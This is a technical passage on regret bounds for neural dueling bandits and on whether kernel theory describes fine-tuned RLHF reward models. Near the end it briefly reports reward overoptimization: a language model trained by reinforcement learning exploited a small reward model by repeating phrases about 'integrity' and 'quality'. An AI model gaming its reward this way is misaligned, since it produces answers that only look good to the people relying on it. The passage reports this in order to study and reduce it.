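Kassraie and Krause bounded γ_T for inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Copying the input into both halves of a mirrored network doesn't increase d, because it leaves all inner products unchanged. Spherical harmonics are the natural building blocks for functions on a sphere, as sines and cosines are for functions on a circle. Those of degree k oscillate about k times around the sphere. There are roughly k^(d−2) of them, and Bietti and Bach had shown that each has an eigenvalue of order k^(−d) under the NTK of a ReLU network.

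The proof splits the kernel at some degree D. Up to that degree there are about D^(d−1) functions, which contribute at most D^(d−1) times a logarithm to the log-determinant. Beyond D, each input contributes at most

Σ k^(d−2) · k^(−d) = Σ k^(−2) ≈ 1/D,

so T inputs contribute about T/D. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, at D = T^(1/d), which gives

γ_T = Õ(T^((d−1)/d)),

where the tilde hides logarithms.

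| Input dimension d | Growth of γ_T | Growth of γ_T√T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^0.5 | T^1.0 |
| 10 | T^0.9 | T^1.4 |
| 768 | T^0.9987 | T^1.4987 |

The last row corresponds to the vectors that many text encoders produce. Without further assumptions about the contexts, the bounds for NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and both neural dueling algorithms are therefore not sublinear for any d ≥ 2.

The calculation gives an upper bound on γ_T, and evenly spread contexts come close to it. For n such contexts, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are about n times those of the kernel. The matrix eigenvalues above 1 correspond to degrees up to about n^(1/d), and there are about n^((d−1)/d) of them.

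In high dimensions the problem appears long before T is large. Salgia and colleagues give the kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer explicitly. Rescaled so that identical inputs score 1, and written in terms of the inner product u of the two inputs, it is

k(u) = [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / (2π) = 0.159 + 0.5u + 0.239u² + …

Suppose each of 2,000 rounds has five drafts, and the 10,000 drafts point in random directions in 768 dimensions. Their inner products are close to zero, so the quadratic and higher terms contribute almost only to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where they add 0.341. With λ = 1, this diagonal contribution makes the log-determinant about 10,000 × log 1.341, or 2,900. The linear term brings the total to about 4,300, while √2,000 is about 45.

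### Keeping the data in separate sets

Adaptive choices add a factor of √γ_T to the confidence bound, which causes part of the excess growth. If the rewards were independent given the inputs, the regret would be of order √(γ_T T), up to logarithmic factors.

Kassraie and Krause achieve this with a "Sup" version of their algorithms, adapted from earlier linear and kernel methods. The learner keeps about log T separate datasets, numbered s = 1, 2 and so on. With noise of scale σ, it starts every round at level 1 with all the arms, computes error bars from that level's data alone, and does one of three things:

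1. If every remaining arm has an error bar below σ/√T, it shows the arm with the highest upper confidence bound and does not store the reward.
2. If some arm has an error bar above σ/2^s, it shows that arm and adds the reward to dataset s.
3. Otherwise, it drops every arm whose upper confidence bound is more than 2σ/2^s below the highest one, and moves to level s + 1.

The error bars depend on inputs, not rewards, and the eliminations before level s use only the other datasets. Whether a reward enters dataset s therefore does not depend on the rewards already in it, so the rewards in dataset s are independent.

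An arm that reaches level s is within about 8/2^s of the best. Dataset s can hold at most about 4^s γ_T log T rewards, because each one shrinks the error bars. If it holds N rewards, their total regret is at most 8N/2^s, and the limit on N turns this into 8√(N γ_T log T). Adding the levels gives √(γ_T T) up to logarithms, or

T^((2d−1)/(2d)).

This bound is sublinear for every d, but barely. At d = 10 it grows like T^0.95, so the bound on average regret falls like T^(−1/20). Halving the bound on average regret then takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many rounds. At d = 768 it takes about 10⁴⁶² times as many.

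The hidden logarithmic factors also matter. For five arms, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, they multiply √(γ_T T) by about 112 after 10,000 rounds. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound is then below T only if γ_T is less than 0.8. After a million rounds, γ_T must be less than 18.

Kayal and colleagues obtain the same rate for duels by working in phases. The Sup version has the advantage of starting each round with all the arms, so it can handle new drafts for every question. But Kassraie and Krause prove their theorem for numerical rewards, and a version for votes would also have to account for the slope of the link function.

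Salgia and colleagues report that Sup algorithms perform poorly in experiments because they explore too much. Their alternative, NeuralGCB, has the same √(γ_T T) rate but explores less. When some arms at a level are still uncertain, it first chooses the arm that looked best at the previous level, and starts exploring only after a fixed number of such rounds. In runs of 2,000 rounds, it had lower regret than NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and the Sup version on both synthetic rewards and the mushroom dataset. NeuralGCB trains a separate network for each level, so 2,000 rounds require 11 networks.

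### The argument that the older bounds are linear

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, a separate paper from *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, argued directly that the bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling grow at least linearly in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

√T · [L + √(λ hᵀH⁻¹h · L)], with L = log det(I + H/λ).

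In one argument, Deb and colleagues choose the rewards h to make hᵀH⁻¹h large. Let u₁, …, u_n be the eigenvectors of H, where n = TK, and λ₁, …, λ_n the eigenvalues. hᵀH⁻¹h is the sum of (u_iᵀh)²/λ_i, so it is large if h has a sizeable component along every eigenvector. They take an h that makes an angle of π/4 with all of them and conclude that the bound is at least T√(K/2).

No vector is at an angle of π/4 to each of n orthogonal directions when n is above 2, because the squared cosines of the angles must add up to 1 and each angle of π/4 contributes 1/2. A vector at equal angles to 50,000 orthogonal directions is 89.7° from each.

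The argument can be repaired, because it needs large components and not small angles. The vector h is a list of TK rewards, so its length can be as large as √(TK). Let h = c(±u₁ ± u₂ … ± u_n), which has a component of size c along every eigenvector. For a suitable choice of signs, all rewards stay between −1 and 1 with c of about 1/√(2 log 2n), or 0.21 for n = 50,000. Writing x_i for λ_i/λ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a lower bound of

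√T · Σ [log(1 + x_i) + c √(log(1 + x_i)/x_i)].

Every term of the sum is at least c, so the expression is at least cKT^(3/2), which is stronger than the original conclusion. For five arms and 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is about a million, although the regret cannot exceed 20,000.

But these rewards are impossible to learn, because random signs make the rewards of different drafts uncorrelated, even if the drafts are almost identical. A simpler example is a reward of 0 or 1 set by a fair coin flip for each new draft. If each round offers two new drafts, the better one has an average reward of ¾, while whichever one the learner chooses has an average of ½. Every algorithm then has an expected regret of T/4 over T rounds, so no correct bound can guarantee sublinear regret in such cases.

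The other argument applies to any rewards. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, then L is at least TK log(1 + λ₀/λ). When λ₀ stays constant as contexts accumulate, L grows linearly in T and the bound grows like T^(3/2).

On a fixed sphere, though, λ₀ cannot stay constant as the number of contexts n grows. If two contexts have a kernel value of k, then λ₀ is at most 1 − k. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, 1 − k is about the angle between the two contexts divided by 2π. Among 50,000 points on a circle, at least two are within an angle of 2π/50,000 of each other, so λ₀ is at most about 1/50,000. In d dimensions, the smallest angle shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(d−1)), and so does λ₀.

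A weaker conclusion still holds if the contexts are spread evenly. In that case λ₀ should shrink at about this rate and no faster, so L would then be at least of order n^((d−2)/(d−1)). At d = 10 that is n^0.89, close to the n^0.9 of Kassraie and Krause, and the regret bound remains linear or worse for every d ≥ 3. In 768 dimensions, treating λ₀ as constant is a good approximation, since it is still about a quarter for the 10,000 random directions above, and halving it at the same rate would take 2⁷⁶⁷ times as many contexts.

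Deb and colleagues describe these results as "Ω(T) regret for NeuralUCB", but the results are lower bounds on another paper's upper bound, not on the regret itself. An upper bound above T gives no information about how the algorithm performs. For example, NDB-UCB did well on Verma and colleagues' synthetic rewards with five features, although its bound would grow like T^1.3 there at the worst-case rate.

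### What a fixed norm bound assumes

The usual way to exclude coin-flip rewards is to assume that the reward function has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space. As Zhou and colleagues note, √(hᵀH⁻¹h) then never exceeds that norm, regardless of the number of contexts. This keeps B fixed but does not change d̃, so NeuralUCB's bound still grows too fast. The Sup theorem also needs a fixed B, but its bound grows more slowly, with √(γ_T T).

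The finite-norm assumption is restrictive in high dimensions, although Kassraie and Krause consider it broad because the NTK's eigenvalues fall more slowly than those of most kernels in the bandit literature. The squared norm is the sum of the function's squared coefficients, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. The eigenvalues fall like k^(−d), so a finite norm requires roughly d/2 derivatives, or about 384 in 768 dimensions.

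Even the network's own units, max(0, w·x), fail this test because they have a kink. The squared coefficients of such a unit at degree k add up to about k^(−4). Dividing by k^(−d) and summing over k gives Σ k^(d−4), which is infinite for d ≥ 3. For a finite number of contexts n, B is still finite, but it should grow roughly like n^0.39 at d = 10, so a thousandfold increase in n would make B about 15 times larger.

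### Contexts with less variety

People often respond to the worst-case rates by pointing out that real data occupy only a small part of the space. If the kernel's eigenvalues on the data fall like i^(−p), about T^(1/p) of them matter after T rounds, so the bound d̃√T is sublinear only if p > 2. For d̃ to be logarithmic in T, the eigenvalues must decay much faster, such as exponentially, not polynomially as Deb and colleagues write.

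For a ReLU network, contexts spread over a smooth q-dimensional surface have p = 1 + 1/q, which is 2 for a curve and less than 2 in higher dimensions. Low-dimensional data therefore improve the rate but do not make the plain bound sublinear. At q = 5, d̃ grows like T^0.83. The Sup version benefits much more. Halving its average regret takes about 4,000 times as many rounds at q = 5, compared with 10⁴⁶² times as many for vectors spread over the whole sphere in 768 dimensions.

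Kassraie and Krause show that the tangent kernel of a network with one convolutional layer, which ignores cyclic shifts of its input, has only about 1/d as many eigenfunctions at each degree as that of a fully connected network. This lowers their bound on γ_T by a constant factor, about 780 for images of 784 pixels, but doesn't change its rate of growth.

The plain bound becomes sublinear if the kernel has a fixed, finite number of features or if the same contexts keep returning. In the first case, Zhou and colleagues' normalized d̃ is at most the number of features. Sun and colleagues rely on the second case when they answer Deb and colleagues by fixing the set of arms. Even then, the log-determinant can exceed √T for thousands of rounds. With twenty distinct contexts, five of which appear in each round, it can reach 156 after 10,000 rounds, when √T is 100, and 249 after a million rounds,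 when √T is 1,000.

However, the proofs assume that no two contexts are identical, and nearly identical contexts make the required width enormous. One condition in Zhou and colleagues' proof requires a width of at least (TK)⁴/λ₀⁴, times further factors. For the 50,000 points on a circle, this exceeds 10³⁷. Contexts that are close together therefore reduce d̃ but raise the required width.

### Smoother activation functions

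Salgia and colleagues replace the ReLU with max(0, z)^s, which becomes smoother as s increases. The kernel's eigenvalues then fall faster, and NeuralGCB has regret of order

T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4)).

This corresponds to γ_T growing like T^((d−1)/(d+2s−2)). At d = 10 the rates are as follows:

| s | γ_T | γ_T√T | √(γ_T T) | Rounds to halve average regret of order √(γ_T T)/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
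| 1 (ReLU) | T^0.9 | T^1.4 | T^0.95 | 1,000,000 times more |
| 2 | T^0.75 | T^1.25 | T^0.875 | 256 times more |
| 6 | T^0.45 | T^0.95 | T^0.725 | 12 times more |

The plain bound is sublinear when s exceeds d/2, so s = 6 is enough at d = 10, but d = 768 would need s = 385. Increasing s makes the kernel smoother, which leaves fewer reward functions with a moderate norm. At d = 10, raising s from 1 to 6 increases the number of derivatives the reward must have from about 5 to about 10.

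In the experiments, all algorithms had lower regret with s = 2 than with the ReLU. But the networks with s = 2 also had 30 hidden units instead of 20 on synthetic data, and 80 instead of 50 on real data, so the activation function may not explain the whole difference.

### A bound without the effective dimension

Deb and colleagues' own algorithm, NeuSquareCB, trains a network by online gradient descent and turns the estimated gaps between arms into selection probabilities, without computing an exploration bonus. With K arms, an arm whose estimate is worse than the best one by some gap gets probability 1/(K + γ·gap), where γ is a tuning constant, and the arm with the best estimate gets the remaining probability. With five arms and γ = 100, an arm with a gap of 0.1 gets 6.7%, and one with a gap of 0.5 gets 1.8%.

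A theorem by Foster and Rakhlin converts the squared-error regret R of the network's predictions into bandit regret of order √(KTR). Deb and colleagues prove that R is of order log T, so the bandit regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the effective dimension d̃, and it holds when an adversary chooses the contexts.

The coin-flip rewards contradict this. The theorem requires bounded expected rewards, inputs of length at most 1 and a positive λ₀. Coin-flip rewards meet all three conditions when every draft is new and the input vectors are mutually orthogonal, and λ₀ then stays constant. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, every learner has expected regret of about 2,500, whereas √(KT) is about 141, and the gap widens as T grows. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every reward function it allows, unless the notation hides a factor that grows with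 T.

The problem seems to be the curvature of the loss. The proof requires the loss for each observation to have a unique minimum and to grow at least as fast as (μ/2) × distance² away from it, with a constant μ. One observation constrains the weights only along its own gradient, so Deb and colleagues add random noise to the network's output, which gives the average loss a curvature of order 1/√m in every other direction. In the linearized network the loss is quadratic, so μ is its smallest curvature, which is of order 1/√m, and the prediction regret is of order √m log T. Deb and colleagues point out that a factor of √m would ruin the result for wide networks.

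The algorithm may still perform well in practice. Deb and colleagues ran it without the added noise on six classification datasets, and every 500 rounds they showed more examples of the class the learner most often got wrong. NeuFastCB, a variant with a cross-entropy-type loss, had the lowest regret on all six. The competing NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling kept only the diagonals of their matrices.

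### Measuring the growth

Kassraie and Krause ran their algorithm NN-UCB on handwritten digits for 10,000 rounds and estimated the information gain during the run. NN-UCB is similar to NeuralUCB but keeps the gradients fixed at θ₀. The inputs had 7,840 dimensions, so the worst-case information gain grows almost linearly in T, but the estimate grew like T^0.45. Regret over 5,000 rounds grew like T^0.75. They attribute the difference to images of digits lying near a low-dimensional surface.

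An exponent of 0.45 would put the digits just below the threshold of ½, but the estimate used only the diagonal of the gradient matrix. The diagonal can only overstate a log-determinant, so the values are upper bounds, but their growth rate is not an upper bound on the true rate. Each diagonal entry grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so its logarithm eventually flattens out however varied the contexts are. The measured regret doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the worst case is too pessimistic for digits.

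Digits are also a poor substitute for drafts written by a language model. A developer could compute log det(I + H/λ) exactly from the kernel matrix for a given network and set of drafts, then repeat the calculation on a random tenth of the drafts. For the plain bound to be sublinear, ten times as many drafts should raise the log-determinant by a factor of less than √10, or about 3.2. The 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions give a factor of about 7.

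## What is measured when large reward models are fine-tuned

The effective dimension is computed from gradients at the starting weights θ₀, so it is relevant to a trained reward model only if training leaves those gradients roughly unchanged. Theory guarantees this for extremely wide networks with random starting weights. Developers instead start from a pretrained language model, so how much the gradients change has to be measured.

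### How developers build a reward model

A pretrained language model turns a text into a vector of activations, and its final layer converts that vector into a score for every possible next word. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a *scalar head*, which has one weight per activation and outputs a single number. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes this step for Llama-3.2-1B, where the vector has 2,048 activations. The developers then use the cross-entropy loss to train the model on comparisons.

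Fine-tuning can update every weight (*full fine-tuning*) or use *low-rank adaptation (LoRA)*, which keeps each pretrained matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the pretrained part of the model initially gives the same outputs as before.

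Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights into reward models on 95,017 comparisons. Such training can be short. *HARVE* (2026) uses three passes over the data, a learning rate of 0.000005 and batches of 16 comparisons, which amounts to about 120 updates for a set of 628 comparisons.

Pretrained weights are not random, so the infinite-width formula for the tangent kernel does not apply to them. One can still compute an *empirical* kernel from the model's gradients, and its features may be better than random ones because they reflect what the model has learned about language.

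The bandit theorems also assume a starting output of zero, which is harder to reproduce. A random head gives every draft an arbitrary starting reward. A head of zeros fixes this but removes most of the tangent features. If the reward is w · φ(x; θ), where φ are the activations and w is the head, then the gradient with respect to the pretrained weights θ is linear in w, so it is zero when w is zero. The starting kernel then depends only on the last-layer activations, and the other layers contribute as soon as w changes.

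Subtracting the starting model's output from the current output avoids both problems, because it sets the starting reward to zero without changing any gradient. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, already includes this subtraction. Its implicit reward for an answer is proportional to log(p/p₀), where p is the answer's probability under the current model and p₀ its probability under a reference model. The two models are normally identical at the start, so the implicit reward starts at zero.

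### Small movement, linearization and a fixed kernel

People often treat three properties of fine-tuning as one: the weights move little relative to their size, the linearization at θ₀ stays accurate, and the kernel stays fixed. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025), for example, infers from small weight changes that the linear approximation holds during fine-tuning. The usual proofs also require large width. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, they assume a stable kernel, deduce that the weights move little, and then use small movement together with large width to justify the assumption.

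The inference can fail even in a model with three weights. Let the reward be a(b₁ − b₂)x, with a = 1, b₁ = 1,000 and b₂ = 999.9, so the output at x = 1 is 0.1. Gradient descent with small steps towards a target of 4.9 ends near a = 2, b₁ = 1,001.2 and b₂ = 998.7. The weight vector has moved by only 0.14% of its length, but the linearization at the starting weights gives an output of about 2.6 instead of 4.9, and the kernel value of x = 1 with itself has risen from 2 to 14. The large weights b₁ and b₂ nearly cancel, so a tiny relative change in them greatly changes the output and its gradient.

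The linearization can also be accurate while the kernel changes. If a head initialized to zero changes and the pretrained weights do not, the reward is exactly linear in the weights that changed, but the full kernel gains terms from every layer. Conversely, the kernel can stay the same while the linearization is inaccurate, because the kernel contains only inner products of gradients, which do not change if all the gradients rotate together.

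### Kernel tests on RoBERTa

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested linearization and kernel stability separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and repeated each task with five random training sets.

The first test was whether a kernel method using the pretrained model's gradients could reach at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. The second evaluated the linearized model at the fine-tuned weights and required it to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The third required the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be below 2.

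The kernel method succeeded on 12 tasks, and eight of those also behaved like a kernel during fine-tuning. These accuracies are for ordinary gradient descent:

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
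| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The thresholds are lenient. A linearization passes even if it misses almost half of the improvement, and a kernel passes as fixed even if all its entries double. The two tests still disagree on some tasks. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, the kernel passed as fixed for all five training sets with 64 examples per class, while the linearization failed for all five.

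The kernel method worked best with a prompt. For sentiment, Malladi and colleagues appended a phrase with a missing word to the review and compared the model's scores for words such as "great" and "terrible". This approach reuses the pretrained final layer. When they attached a new classification head instead, the kernel method scored up to 16 percentage points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points.

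Their theory explains the difference. It assumes that as the pretrained model widens, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output tends to zero on every example of the new task. A sufficiently wide model has therefore nearly solved the task before fine-tuning and needs only a slight adjustment. They note that a model with a randomly initialized head can't meet this condition.

A reward model normally has such a head. If its outputs all start at zero, it predicts a probability of 50% for every comparison, and the derivative of its loss has size ½ at any network width. The theorem of Verma and colleagues requires this starting point, which the theorem about prompts excludes. A reward model that prompts the language model with "Is this a good answer?" and compares the scores for "Yes" and "No" would be closer to the tasks on which fine-tuning behaved like a kernel method.

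The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. The kernel solved AG News, a news classification task, but fine-tuning on that task with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, did not behave like a kernel. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task in the kernel regime, but that the best-performing rate was larger and made training more complicated. Developers who choose the rate by accuracy may therefore leave the regime without noticing.

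Adam also has a different kernel. Early in training it behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so the relevant kernel is ⟨g(x), sign g(x′)⟩, which isn't symmetric. The theorem of Verma and colleagues depends only on where training ends, so it would apply to Adam if Adam reached a point with zero gradient near θ₀. If training stops earlier, the fit depends on the optimizer.

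Malladi and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent behaves like a kernel method, then LoRA with a large enough rank has almost the same kernel, because its gradients are random projections of the full ones. At rank 16, such a projection changes a squared length by about 35% for a single matrix and a single text position. The errors partly cancel across matrices, and would fall to about 2% if there were 224 independent matrices that contributed equally. The result does not imply that LoRA makes training lazy when full fine-tuning isn't.

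### Weight drift and kernel change in larger models

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) measured weight movement and kernel change in LLaMA 3-8B when fine-tuned on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Relative weight movement stayed below 1.1% when averaged within each group of weights and below 0.8% over the whole model. The attention weights that carry content moved most, and those that determine where the model attends moved least.

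They also compared kernel matrices K₀ and K₁ from before and after training, using the *alignment*

⟨K₀, K₁⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖K₁‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the matrices when each is read as one long vector. Across four layers and five text positions, the alignment on BoolQ was between 0.95 and 0.99, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the median after one pass was 0.942, and three more passes hardly changed it. Nearly all of the kernel's movement thus came early, in the first pass.

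An alignment of 0.98 leaves a difference of about 20% of the matrix's size even after the best rescaling, and an alignment of 0.942 leaves 34%. On BoolQ, then, the weights moved by less than 1% while the kernel changed by about 20%. Kowsher and Chen caution that small weight changes are only indirect evidence of linearity and that their results do not establish exact laziness.

Alignment can also stay high when the kernel changes. It ignores scale, so it is exactly 1 in the model with three weights, although the kernel grew sevenfold. It is also not very sensitive to the differences that matter for preferences. Suppose the kernel value between the two drafts about bleach on wool falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while each draft's kernel value with itself stays at 1. The alignment is still 0.96, but a vote depends on the difference between the drafts' features, and the squared length of that difference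 has risen from 0.2 to 1.

The kernel in these measurements also appears to be the inner product of hidden activations at one layer, whereas the tangent kernel is the inner product of gradients with respect to all weights. Stable activations are evidence that the features passed to later layers changed little, but the tangent kernel also depends on how those layers respond to the features.

Other work gives a mixed picture:

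- *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) computed gradient kernels from the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 samples. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed the kernel very little, while the change after supervised fine-tuning varied much more.
- *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one training example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This is weaker than a fixed kernel because the overall scale can change.
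- *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is in the linear regime when a penalty keeps the weights near their pretrained values. That penalty plays the same role as the proximity penalty in the bandit theorems, so the argument covers models trained with it and not fine-tuning in general.

These results concern classification, question answering or the training of a language model's own answers, so applying them to reward models is an inference. Reward modeling is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to the other kind of training in the Qwen2.5 experiment, and the kernel was less stable under supervised fine-tuning. Reward models also usually have a new head and are trained on far more data than was used in the RoBERTa tasks. On one of those tasks, SNLI, the kernel fell further behind as the training set grew. On this evidence, reward models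 seem more likely than prompted classifiers to leave the kernel regime.

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) linearized the DPO loss, which gave a logistic regression whose inputs are gradient differences between preferred and rejected answers. The same kind of vector enters V in NDB-UCB. In models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries in these vectors were close to zero. They attribute this to cancellation between the gradients of words that appear in both answers.

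This sparsity describes the features before training and does not show that they stay fixed. The theory also assumes that some weight change ranks every training pair correctly and that training continues forever. Under these assumptions, the direction of the update converges but its length grows without limit, so the weights eventually leave any region where a first-order approximation could be accurate. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the kernel in DPO can change from step to step.

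To test a reward model directly, a developer would compare the trained model's reward difference on held-out pairs of drafts with the difference its linearization predicts at the same weights. The developer would then compute the kernel of gradient differences before and after training. These steps would measure the quantities in Theorem 1, which the alignment of single-draft kernels does not.

### Reward models with a frozen backbone

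If developers freeze the pretrained part (the *backbone*) and train only the scalar head, the reward is w · φ(x), where the activations φ(x) are fixed. The reward is exactly linear in w, so the kernel never changes and the analysis requires no minimum width. The loss is also convex, so an optimizer can find its minimum. Confidence bounds for linear dueling bandits then apply directly if the true reward is also linear in the activations.

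The error bars can be too wide to be useful. Suppose there are 2,048 activations and 95,017 votes, and the feature differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. With λ = B = 1, δ = 0.05 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula of Verma and colleagues without its linearization terms gives an error bar of about 77 for a typical pair, although rewards can differ by at most 2. If the differences vary in only 50 equally strong directions, the error bar is 3.7, or 1.9 with the sharper noise scale of ½.

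A frozen head therefore needs data that vary in few directions. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, a penalty that sets many head weights to zero selected a small subset of activations and raised test accuracy. This suggests that a few features can predict preferences well, but a learner that doesn't know them in advance still has to search for them.

Kowsher and Chen report "effective ranks" between 1.5 and 5.2 for several language models, where effective rank is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. These low values don't imply small regret bounds, because the bounds depend on the log-determinant, which can be large even when the effective rank is small. For example, a kernel matrix with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1 has an effective rank of 2, but its log-determinant with λ = 1 is 700.

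The assumption of a linear reward also costs accuracy. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared a frozen backbone with full fine-tuning on 8,000 training examples, along with a method that trains all weights but regularizes the hidden activations:

| Training | Same distribution | HHH Alignment (new distribution) | MT Bench (new distribution) |
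|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| All weights | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| All weights, regularized activations | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

Full fine-tuning fitted the training distribution better than the frozen model did, but scored lower on HHH Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The paper attributes the lower score to distorted pretrained features and says full fine-tuning can outperform the frozen model when there is enough data.

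These numbers suggest that activations change in a way that matters, but they do not rule out lazy training. Training all weights adds the gradients of every layer to the kernel, so a fully trained model could beat one that trains only the head even if its training were lazy. Separating the two explanations would require a third model, linearized in all of its weights.

Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They adapt the backbone to comparisons, freeze it, and then train five separate heads on top to predict scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Each head applies a sigmoid to a linear function of activations from six layers, and the reward is the average of the five scores.

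If the kernel changes early in training and then settles, this order of training could allow the linear theory to apply. A developer could adapt the features on one set of votes, freeze them, and fit a linear head on a fresh set. Conditional on the first set, the features are fixed, so the noise bound applies to the second. It would not apply if the same votes were used to train both the features and the head. Wang and colleagues don't separate the data this way, since they draw the examples for their heads from the comparisons that already trained the backbone, although the heads learn from other language models' scores instead of votes.

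Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also freeze the reward model's backbone, but later, and keep training its head and an attention block while reinforcement learning changes the language model. The attention block is nonlinear in its weights, so the exact linear theory no longer applies.

### Error bars from gradients after training

Tangent features can still be useful when training is not lazy. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a reward model with LoRA in the usual way and then linearized it around the *trained* weights. Their method, the *Laplace approximation*, treats the uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. In the linearized model, the variance of the reward for an answer x is

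Λ(x) = g(x)ᵀ (λI + Σ μ′(z_s) Δg_s Δg_sᵀ)⁻¹ g(x),

where z_s is the fitted reward difference of pair s and all gradients are with respect to the LoRA weights after training. This has the same form as the squared exploration bonus with variance weighting. It requires the model to be nearly linear only over the range of weights that the data leave plausible, not over the whole distance from θ₀.

Yang and colleagues subtract the error bar, a multiple of √Λ or Λ, from the reward so that answers with uncertain rewards score lower, whereas NDB-UCB adds its error bar to encourage exploration. They do this to prevent *overoptimization*, in which a language model finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In one of their examples, a language model trained by reinforcement learning kept repeating phrases about "integrity" and "quality". The small reward model scored this answer 7.1,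 while the larger model used as the standard scored it −0.9.

In their main experiment, a small reward model with 70 million weights learned from preferences generated by the standard, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. They sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and picked the highest-scoring one among n. When they used the plain reward, the standard's scores for the chosen answers eventually fell as n increased. Subtracting the uncertainty gave considerably better results, and there was little difference between the two penalties.

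The method has no guarantee like Theorem 1, since the gradients depend on the votes and developers choose the multiplier. It also measures the uncertainty of a single reward, which includes the absolute level that votes cannot determine. The variance of a reward difference would be more relevant for choosing among answers to the same prompt.

### Does Theorem 1 cover RLHF reward models?

Verma and colleagues describe the RLHF reward model as a neural network that takes embeddings from a pretrained language model as input and minimizes their loss. This suggests a new network on top of a frozen language model. The premises about the network and the optimizer can be compared across that design and the two discussed above:

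| Premise | Wide network on frozen embeddings | Linear head on frozen activations | Backbone trained fully or with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | holds | unnecessary | fails |
| Zero output at the start | holds with mirrored halves | holds with a zero head | fails with a random head |
| Width of order T¹⁴ | fails | unnecessary | fails |
| The linear model can reproduce the rewards | holds on a finite list, with unknown B | only if the reward is linear in the activations | unknown |
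| Zero gradient at the end | requires very accurate training | achievable | unlikely after a few passes |

The theorem's width requirement rules out both the wide network and the trained backbone. For 95,017 votes, the required width of T¹⁴ is about 10⁷⁰ units per layer, ignoring constants, while LLaMA 3-8B has 4,096 activations per layer. At a width of 4,096 and with λ = 1, the theorem's linearization error is about a million, leaving out the constant, logarithm and depth factor. The theorem would then guarantee only that a reward difference between −2 and 2 is correct to within a few million.

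The loss also differs. Verma and colleagues state that RLHF minimizes their loss, which includes the proximity penalty, but the reward-model objectives given by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues contain only the cross-entropy part. Training for a few passes with a small learning rate may also keep the weights close to θ₀, but it does not produce the balance between votes and penalty that the proof relies on.

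The assumptions about rewards and labels are also doubtful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no answer can be preferred to another more than 88% of the time, but nearly everyone would prefer a correct answer to repeated nonsense. A wider range would allow stronger preferences, but it makes κ_μ much smaller, which loosens the regret bound. The theory also assumes that labels are votes with BTL noise. Huang and colleagues instead form new training pairs from the answers that their reward model already scores highest and lowest, so errors in the labels may not average out.

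The noise bound allows any choice of pairs that depends only on earlier votes, so the pairs don't have to be chosen by NDB-UCB. This matters for RLHF datasets, whose pairs are usually selected by other means. With such a dataset, the error bar is wider for answers unlike those it contains.

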